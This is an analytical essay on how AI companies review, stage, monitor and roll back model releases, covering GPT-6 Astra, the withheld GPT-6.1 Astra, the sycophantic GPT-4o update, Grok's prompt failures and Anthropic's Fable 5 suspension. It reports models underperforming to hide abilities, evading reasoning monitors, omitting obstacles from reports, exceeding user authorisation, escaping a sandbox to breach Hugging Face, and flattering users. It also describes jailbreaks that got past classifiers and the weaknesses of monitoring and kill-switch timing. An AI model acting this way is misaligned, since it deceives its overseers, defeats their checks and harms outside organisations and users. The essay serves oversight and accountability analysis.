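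A model's ability to underperform undetected still matters because the whole procedure starts from test scores. It matters less for cybersecurity, where Astra already has the highest rating. In biology and AI research, where OpenAI has not rated its models Critical, a model with a hidden ability could be rated too low. The Preparedness Framework directs OpenAI to use tests that overcome deliberate underperformance, or else to assume a conservative upper limit on the model's abilities.

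OpenAI concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk enough, and began the release on 3 September. It limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose in either of its two September posts what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended or whether the board committee had reviewed the decision.

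OpenAI also had no published standard for judging safeguards at the Critical level. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, it described Astra's protections and declared them sufficient in the same post. They may well have been sufficient, but OpenAI had not said publicly beforehand what result would have counted as a failure.

OpenAI continued to change the assessment after the release. According to the change log in Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026), the company added updated alignment test results on 22 September. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An appendix can be a reasonable way to document a new product built on a model that OpenAI has already reviewed, if someone checks whether the earlier findings still hold for always-on agents.

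### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. At the end of September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the plan because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back.

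OpenAI sets stricter conditions for highly capable models but can still release them if it considers the safeguards adequate. It began selling GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest danger rating in cybersecurity, in early September. It withheld that model's successor because of how the successor behaved.

OpenAI did release its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found that it was less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted the model's refusals in response. It was the first model OpenAI released externally at the High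 level for AI research.

These decisions are consistent with a rule that a new model must behave roughly as well as the last one released, though some individual declines are allowed, but the Preparedness Framework contains no such rule. A fixed minimum for each kind of behaviour would be better, because it would stop small declines from adding up and let outsiders see how far GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short.

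thezvi makes a harsher criticism: if models increasingly recognise tests, and their work becomes more demanding, then a similar score means that safety is getting worse. The evidence on this is mixed. In one study, OpenAI examined models that often reason about what a test is looking for, and found that they heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect from a model on its best behaviour for the examiner. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. That supports using such tests to compare models, but it is much weaker support for treating a score as the rate of misbehaviour that customers will encounter.

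### Can anyone check the company's own interest?

In every procedure described here, the company that earns money from a release also decides whether to release. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged in a lawsuit against OpenAI that its culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The conflict of interest exists whatever a court finds. A chief executive choosing between a delay and a hard-to-measure risk has good reason to hope that the risk is small.

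Self-review can also fail without greed. Staff who built a system and share the same assumptions about it can miss the same danger, even when they sincerely want to find it. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reported.

AI companies have sometimes made decisions that went against commercial pressure. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and slowed the development of that model's predecessor, and it said that stricter security had brought great cost and delays to its research. But it made these decisions in the months after a notorious accident, when another accident might have harmed it more than a delay would. A similar decision made under less scrutiny would be better evidence that a company will resist commercial pressure.

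Boards offer a more formal check. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and it can reverse the chief executive's decision. The committee can do this only if it learns of a doubtful release in time. OpenAI began releasing Astra only two days after confirming its rating, although the committee may have been following the case since August.

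Outside reviewers could supply the independent judgement that management lacks. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, under which their staff would work as "embedded assessors". Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR is examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

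The terms give the assessors some independence. OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

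Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

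The restriction on conversations is probably the most damaging. Assessors can run their own tests on a model, but they need employees to tell them which worrying results never reached a report, or which deadline shortened a review. Employees are unlikely to disclose this if the company must be told about the conversation first.

Publication has a similar limit. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, which a company concerned only with sales might have left out. But it published this on the day of the release, so outside experts could criticise the decision only after it was made.

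Boards, assessors and publication make a reckless decision easier to discover and more embarrassing, but only the board can stop a release. OpenAI could strengthen all three with little extra work. It already promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so it could publish a summary of each one with the system card and note whether the chief executive followed it. If the group and the chief executive never disagreed over many releases, readers would have reason to question how independent the group's advice was.

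## How flawed updates reached users in 2025

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers risks of disaster, while updates meant to improve ChatGPT's personality go through a more ordinary product review. In April 2025, a version of GPT-4o passed that review even though it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two failures with its chatbot Grok, in May and July. Both began with changes to Grok's instructions or surrounding code, and xAI admitted that one of the changes had skipped review.

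### What OpenAI changed in GPT-4o

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a review OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, describes how the company updates GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model since May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff test many small training adjustments separately, combine them in a single model and evaluate that model for launch.

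OpenAI guides reinforcement learning with several scores at once, called reward signals. They measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and changing one weight changes how much influence the other signals have.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.68 to 0.62. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. Giving users' ratings more weight can therefore change which answer wins, even though the main signal's scores stay the same.

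OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Memory of past conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

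After interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give the same main cause in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so OpenAI could find the fault only by testing the combined model.

### What the checks measured

OpenAI first tested the combined model with offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, in this case covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of these tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, and its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the launch process did not include a check for it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed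 a test for sycophancy in 2022.

Experienced model designers also talked with the new version, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check", to catch things that automated tests miss. Some testers said the model felt slightly off.

OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found the model too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem without entering it in the formal test results. If the employees are right, though, OpenAI's staff had identified the fault before launch, and the company's account makes their warning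 sound vaguer than it was.

Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested for harm a malicious user might do with the model. They also covered its answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. OpenAI measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception too, mainly to track overall progress. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, only the candidates with the highest scores for intelligence and safety went on to a trial with users. A model that praises a foolish business plan doesn't help an attacker, so it could do well on most of these tests.

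The user trial was an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day.

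OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then used the same kind of ratings to judge it, so the trial was badly suited to detecting flattery. If the training had taught the model to win approval by flattering users, the flattery would have raised its ratings in the trial and looked like an improvement. Even a much larger trial would only have measured that approval more precisely.

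### Why OpenAI overruled its testers

OpenAI saw the decision as a choice between good test results and a few people's subjective impressions. It launched the update because the trial users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison considered that decision the biggest mistake in the episode (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025, a commentary on OpenAI's review).

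The favourable results gave OpenAI almost no information about the testers' particular worry, because the offline tests didn't measure flattery and the user trial rewarded it. The testers were the only people in the process well placed to notice it. OpenAI had some reason to launch despite their unease, since people who have worked on a product for years may dislike a new tone that customers enjoy, and a company that let any uneasy tester stop a launch would release very little. But it could have held the launch for a few days while someone wrote a test for the behaviour the testers had described.

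Commercial goals made the trial's result harder to resist. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. An overly agreeable model can raise that share.

### From launch to rollback

OpenAI withdrew the update in stages:

- **24–25 April:** It began the rollout on Thursday and completed it on Friday. It had expected a fairly subtle change, so it made no special effort to announce it.
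- **27 April:** After two days of monitoring, it concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
- **28 April:** It began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable.
- **29 April:** The rollback was complete for free users, and Sam Altman expected to finish it for paying users later that day, The Decoder (2025) reported.

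Rewriting the system prompt was the fastest remedy, but OpenAI later acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that such edits affect a model's answers less than further training does.

More seriously, OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because the March version had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding.

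In March, before the April update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. The reporters do not tie the cases to the April update, and they describe the problems as continuing through the spring and summer, long after OpenAI had withdrawn that update. A rollback also restores the previous version's faults, so a company needs to know whether that version was acceptable.

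### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

In its review of 2 May, OpenAI promised to:

- treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement
- add sycophancy tests to the launch process and improve its other tests and user trials
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
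- offer, "in some cases", an early "alpha" phase that interested users could join
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

OpenAI kept its promise about sycophancy tests when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, scoring the models on conversations resembling real ones. GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better, while the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so the low test scores might partly reflect models learning to satisfy the scoring method. This is less worrying given OpenAI's early measurements of real conversations, in which sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

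OpenAI also examined at least one incremental update much more fully than the April update. When it retrained GPT-5 Instant in October 2025 to respond better to users in distress, it created new sets of test conversations and published a comparison of the August and October versions (OpenAI). But that update was intended to improve safety, so the comparison is weak evidence about how OpenAI reviews a routine change of tone.

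Evidence that bad behaviour now blocks launches is mixed. In the clearest case in favour, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for overstepping its permissions, a far more serious problem than an irritating personality. But a measured decline doesn't always stop a release. According to the GPT-5 system card, the main model did significantly worse than GPT-4o at avoiding threatening hate content and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI released it anyway, promising improvements and noting that its researchers had judged the sexual content to be low in severity. These were declines in filtering forbidden content, which OpenAI's May promise didn't specifically mention. But that promise also didn't define how serious a behaviour problem must be to block a launch, so outsiders can't tell when OpenAI has broken it.

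It is even harder to check whether testers now have more influence. Good evidence would be a case where they stopped an update that had scored well and pleased trial users.

There is little sign that OpenAI has run the alpha phase with ordinary users. It previewed its GPT-5.6 models in 2026 with a small group of trusted partners and organisations, and excluded ChatGPT. Businesses testing a model in their own software are unlikely to discover how it affects somebody who confides in it every night. Leaving out ordinary users breaks no commitment, because OpenAI had promised an alpha phase only in some cases.

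OpenAI's announcements improved at first. On 12 May 2025 it announced a minor edit to GPT-4o's instructions that made the model call the image generator more reliably. In June it warned that an update to the voice feature could reduce audio quality and produce stray sounds resembling advertisements. But its release notes for four updates to the Instant models between February and May 2026 listed no known limitations. The notes also didn't mention the January 2026 cuts to GPT-5.2's thinking time until 4 February.

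OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. A team with such a target has a reason to interpret an ambiguous sycophancy score generously, though none of this shows that OpenAI relaxed its checks.

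### Grok in May: a change that skipped review

Grok answers people who mention it in posts on X, the social network that xAI owns. On 14 May 2025 it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, including a question about business software. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said its code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", but did not name the person or explain how they had done it.

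xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change, add checks to stop employees from altering a prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI had faced this problem before. Igor Babuschkin, a senior member of the company, had written in a since-deleted post that an employee had changed Grok's prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Willison reproduces the post in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*.

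### Grok in July: old instructions return

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to a change made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July in code that fed into the bot. The change unexpectedly restored old instructions. According to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the change stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m.

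xAI's engineers looked for the cause by running ablations, experiments in which they removed parts of the system to see what changed. They blamed three of Grok's instructions: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. Grok therefore tended to post hateful replies in threads full of hateful posts. GPT-4o had a similar fault, in that it also went along with users too readily, but xAI had produced the fault in Grok without any training.

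Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told members of Congress in a letter that nobody had altered the model's weights or training data and that the problem lay in the software connecting the model to X. She called it "a bug, plain and simple" and said that xAI conducts "extensive evaluations" before updating Grok, Jewish Insider reported. If those evaluations examined only the model, they could not have found a fault in the software around it. Another group of lawmakers had asked what tests xAI completed before updates and whether it had followed a different process in May (U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025)).

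xAI's explanation also leaves some doubt about the cause. Over the preceding weekend, the company had deliberately added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported. That line may have contributed, although xAI's experiments pointed to the old instructions.

The July failure also revealed a weakness in the remedy from May. Willison found that the sentence about political correctness appeared nowhere in the history of Grok's published prompts. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the public could review only what someone had copied. He recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it went live.

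xAI said that it had deleted the old instructions and added tests before release. In March 2026, X was again investigating Grok for racist and offensive posts, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). Those posts came in response to users' prompts and need not have involved an update, so they do not show that the new checks on changes had failed.

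### Wrong measurements and missing reviews

OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update but approved it on the wrong evidence. To prevent a repeat, it needed a test for flattery and a rule that let its testers' doubts delay a launch. Neither would have helped xAI in May, when someone changed the prompt without review. xAI needed technical controls that blocked any prompt change until a second person approved it.

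The July incident is harder to classify because xAI never made clear whether anyone had reviewed the code change. The change may have gone live without review, or a reviewer may have approved it without realising that it would revive old instructions, in which case the review examined too little of the system. Either way, a test of the complete bot, including its instructions and a sample of hostile threads from X, would have had a good chance of exposing the problem.

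xAI could also have caught both changes without testing Grok's behaviour, by having software continually compare the instructions in use with the last approved set and raise an alarm at any difference. The same alarm would have been useless to OpenAI in April, because the model it was serving to users was exactly the one it had approved.

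## Staged release, monitoring and rollback

When a company approves a faulty update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the fault may only appear once people use it. In a staged release, the company gives the update to a small or selected group first and widens access as evidence comes in, so fewer people are exposed to an undiscovered fault. This only works if the company notices the harm while the group is still small and can roll the update back.

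### Forms of staged release

Staged release of language models goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It published larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Because anyone could download each version, OpenAI was limiting the model's capability rather than the number of people who had it, and it could not take a version back after release.

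A company that hosts its model can choose who gets an update. In a trial with randomly chosen users, such as the A/B test of GPT-4o, the people who get the update are otherwise like everyone else, so a large difference between them and other users probably comes from the update. Opt-in testers are less representative, because people who volunteer for unfinished software tend to be enthusiasts, but they know to look for faults and are more likely to report them.

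Companies often release models with dangerous skills to vetted organisations first. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Defenders could then find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and also restricted initial access to it, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

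A company can also release a model widely but hold back some of what it can do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released one underlying model under two names on 9 June 2026. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and the public got Fable 5. Fable 5's classifiers blocked dangerous hacking requests, along with many that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made it much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, described the release as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

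Holding back features harms legitimate users. Axios reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions would also stop some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems. The harm is worse when users don't know about the limits. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic retreated from such limits a day after launch, when AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Hidden limits also make the evidence from a staged release unreliable, since testers can't tell whether a model is unable to do something or has been prevented from doing it.

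### How many conversations it takes to find a harm

Suppose an update causes serious harm in a fraction *p* of conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others. The chance that one conversation passes without harm is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* conversations all do is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that a trial contains at least one harm is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a trial of 5,000 conversations has about a 5% chance of including at least one case, and a trial of 300,000 has about a 95% chance.

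If an update causes harm in a proportion *p* of conversations, a trial needs about 3/*p* conversations to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one case. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* conversations must fall to 5%, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Conversely, after 300,000 harmless conversations, a company can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, but it can't claim a much lower rate with the same confidence. At one in 100,000, if each of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in April 2025 had one conversation a week, about 5,000 people a week would be harmed.

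The company also has to find out that a harm occurred. Suppose it gives the update to 5 million people, 1% of those weekly users, and each has one conversation. About 50 of them will be seriously harmed. If each harmed user has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that the company receives any report is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, which leaves about a 36% chance that it receives none. The chance of two or more reports, which might start to look like a pattern, is about 26%.

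If users report a fraction *r* of harms, the company needs 3/(*rp*) conversations for a 95% chance of at least one report.

| Rate of harm | Conversations for a 95% chance that a harm occurs | Conversations for a 95% chance of a report, if users report 2% of harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1.5 billion |

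These figures assume that the old version never caused this harm, so one case is enough to show a problem with the update. Often the old version caused it too. If the update doubles the rate from one to two cases per 100,000 conversations, and each version handles 300,000 conversations, the company should expect three cases from the old version and six from the new one. Chance could easily produce a gap that size. Each version would need to handle about 1.2 million conversations before the expected gap was twice its typical random variation, even if the company learned of every case.

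Automated monitoring helps by raising the 2%. If software caught half of all harms, the 15 million conversations in the table would fall to 600,000. But monitoring also produces false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000 would raise about 5,000 false alarms in the trial of 5 million people, against 25 real cases, so someone would have to check about 200 false alarms for every real case.

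### What a trial can miss

Some harms develop too slowly for a short trial to detect, however many users it includes. For example, a person may come to depend on a chatbot over months of nightly conversations, which a ten-day trial would miss. A company could look for slow harms by keeping a small, randomly chosen group on the old version for several months after launch and comparing their wellbeing with that of other users. But this would be hard to justify if the company suspected that the old version was unsafe.

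The formula also fails for misuse, because attackers are not a fixed fraction of users. Vetting is supposed to exclude them, so an uneventful trial among Glasswing partners gives almost no evidence of what criminals would do with the same model. Attackers also copy each other. A method of getting round a model's refusals might appear in no conversations for a month and in thousands the day after somebody posts it online.

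Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, which OpenAI lists among the limitations of its alignment results for Astra. Staged release is less prone to this problem than laboratory testing because people are giving the model real work. OpenAI's staff, for example, found failures in its long-running model that earlier tests had missed. But the first users can only reveal how a model behaves in the situations they create. A security firm that supervises the model closely won't learn what it does for a customer who leaves it running over the weekend with access to his email.

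### What OpenAI's monitoring figures measure

OpenAI uses software to monitor its models because staff can't read millions of conversations or follow thousands of agents at once. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a word or word fragment, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. The investigators examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or destructive behaviour, and can then alert staff.

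The monitoring overhead of about 20% that OpenAI reported in August 2026 is a share of "the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a model to produce output. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that OpenAI did not say how much of its computing it monitors. If it monitored half of its inference, for example, the overhead would be about 10% of its total inference compute. The figure also varies considerably between workloads, and it describes internal research. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all public use of Astra that involves tools. It calls the overhead of this significant but gives no percentage in the system card's summary.

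OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting the activity, so it could meet this target even if the system took a day to detect a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI tested this new monitoring system by replaying recorded activity from July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even a slow response could have prevented the breach with that much warning. But OpenAI had already studied the incident, and the replay couldn't show whether the people on duty would have understood the alert and acted on it.

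An earlier replay has the same weakness. OpenAI tested the monitor for its long-running model on a small set of cases in which the model had already misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. But OpenAI had used those failures to improve the safeguards, so new kinds of failure would be a harder test.

The September incident, when a model in training reached the internet, was a real test of the system. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued until staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. It should have stopped automatically, and when it didn't, staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. If the alert was in the most serious category,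 OpenAI's rule from August called for a pause some 45 minutes after the breach.

These times also come from incidents that the monitoring caught. Mediafax reported in *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian report, that OpenAI later found earlier cases of the same kind that the system had not always flagged at the expected severity. It also reported that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June, which OpenAI discovered 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity. Including such cases would make the average much longer than 15 minutes.

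Monitoring depends partly on a model's written reasoning, which research by Anthropic and others has found does not always accurately describe what the model is doing. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in this reasoning, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This is a practical concern because Astra is better able to control its reasoning. The detectors that inspect internal activity offer some protection, since they don't rely on what the model writes.

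### From an alert to a halt

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a faster way to stop research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs involving models and can stop them. Each job gets an identification number, and whenever it needs output from a model, the software running that model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Once staff or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room rejects further requests.

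A stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported that Control Room refuses every request if it breaks down. This is a sensible design, since a fault in Control Room then stops the work instead of leaving it unsupervised. The job's own program may keep running after a stop, but it gets nothing more from the model.

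The 35 seconds begin when the order arrives. If OpenAI used its full 30-minute alert target and the full 30 minutes for review, a model could act for about an hour after detection, and Control Room's speed would make almost no difference. In September, Control Room could have replaced the manual shutdown, but only after a person or the monitoring software had decided to stop the run. Clear authority to stop a job on suspicion would probably save more time than eliminating the 35 seconds.

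According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has not released independent measurements of Control Room's performance, or said how often the system has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. METR's assessment of OpenAI's monitoring may provide some of this evidence. Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI takes down its public models by separate means, so the 35-second figure doesn't describe how quickly it could withdraw a model from ChatGPT. In 2025, OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o.

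### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback works best for a chatbot that runs on the company's servers and only replies to users. If the company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies other people hold. An agent may also have sent messages, deleted files or copied passwords before the company withdrew it, and restoring the old model does not undo those actions. The company then has to trace what the agent did and warn the people affected. By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations that its agents had bypassed their security controls or otherwise affected their systems in unwanted ways.

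Other companies' products depend on the model too. A business may have spent months adjusting its instructions to suit one model, and those instructions can stop working if the model is suddenly replaced. Customers on fixed versions avoid surprise updates, but they need a tested alternative in case their version is withdrawn. Withdrawing an update early is usually less disruptive, because customers build more software around it the longer it stays in service.

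Users also become attached to a model's personality. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so many people objected that the company restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, even though it had scored much worse than GPT-5 for flattery. A model's popularity is a poor guide to whether withdrawing it is justified, because the quality a company wants to remove may be the one some users would miss most.

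If a company restores last month's filters along with last month's weights, it also undoes any fixes it has made to the filters since then. It should therefore be able to restore each part separately. It should also test the combination, because the old weights may never have been run with the new filters.

### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its launch because of a government order. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using them. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

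The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested older and less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It says that many of them found the same vulnerabilities and that all of them could produce the demonstration.

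If that is right, the method gave an attacker almost nothing new, and the suspension was out of proportion to this finding. The comparison comes from the company that wanted the order lifted, although it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. Even if the comparison is right, officials had reason to be cautious, because on 12 June they could not rule out that a method which unlocked a minor ability would also unlock a dangerous one. Anthropic has since said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, by the time the models returned.

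Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days because he includes the wait until 1 July. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services had to wait longer.

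The episode showed that Anthropic could switch a model off for everybody or block particular requests, but could not exclude one legally defined group at short notice. A company that expects governments to restrict its models by nationality would need to verify its customers before an order arrives, which would mean collecting identity documents from millions of people who pose no danger.

Anthropic has proposed that companies score each jailbreak on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score low on added ability. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. But the proposal doesn't specify a score at which a company should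 withdraw the model, so in the next dispute the company and the government could agree on how serious a jailbreak is and still disagree about whether to suspend access.

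## What would count as proof that a model is safe enough

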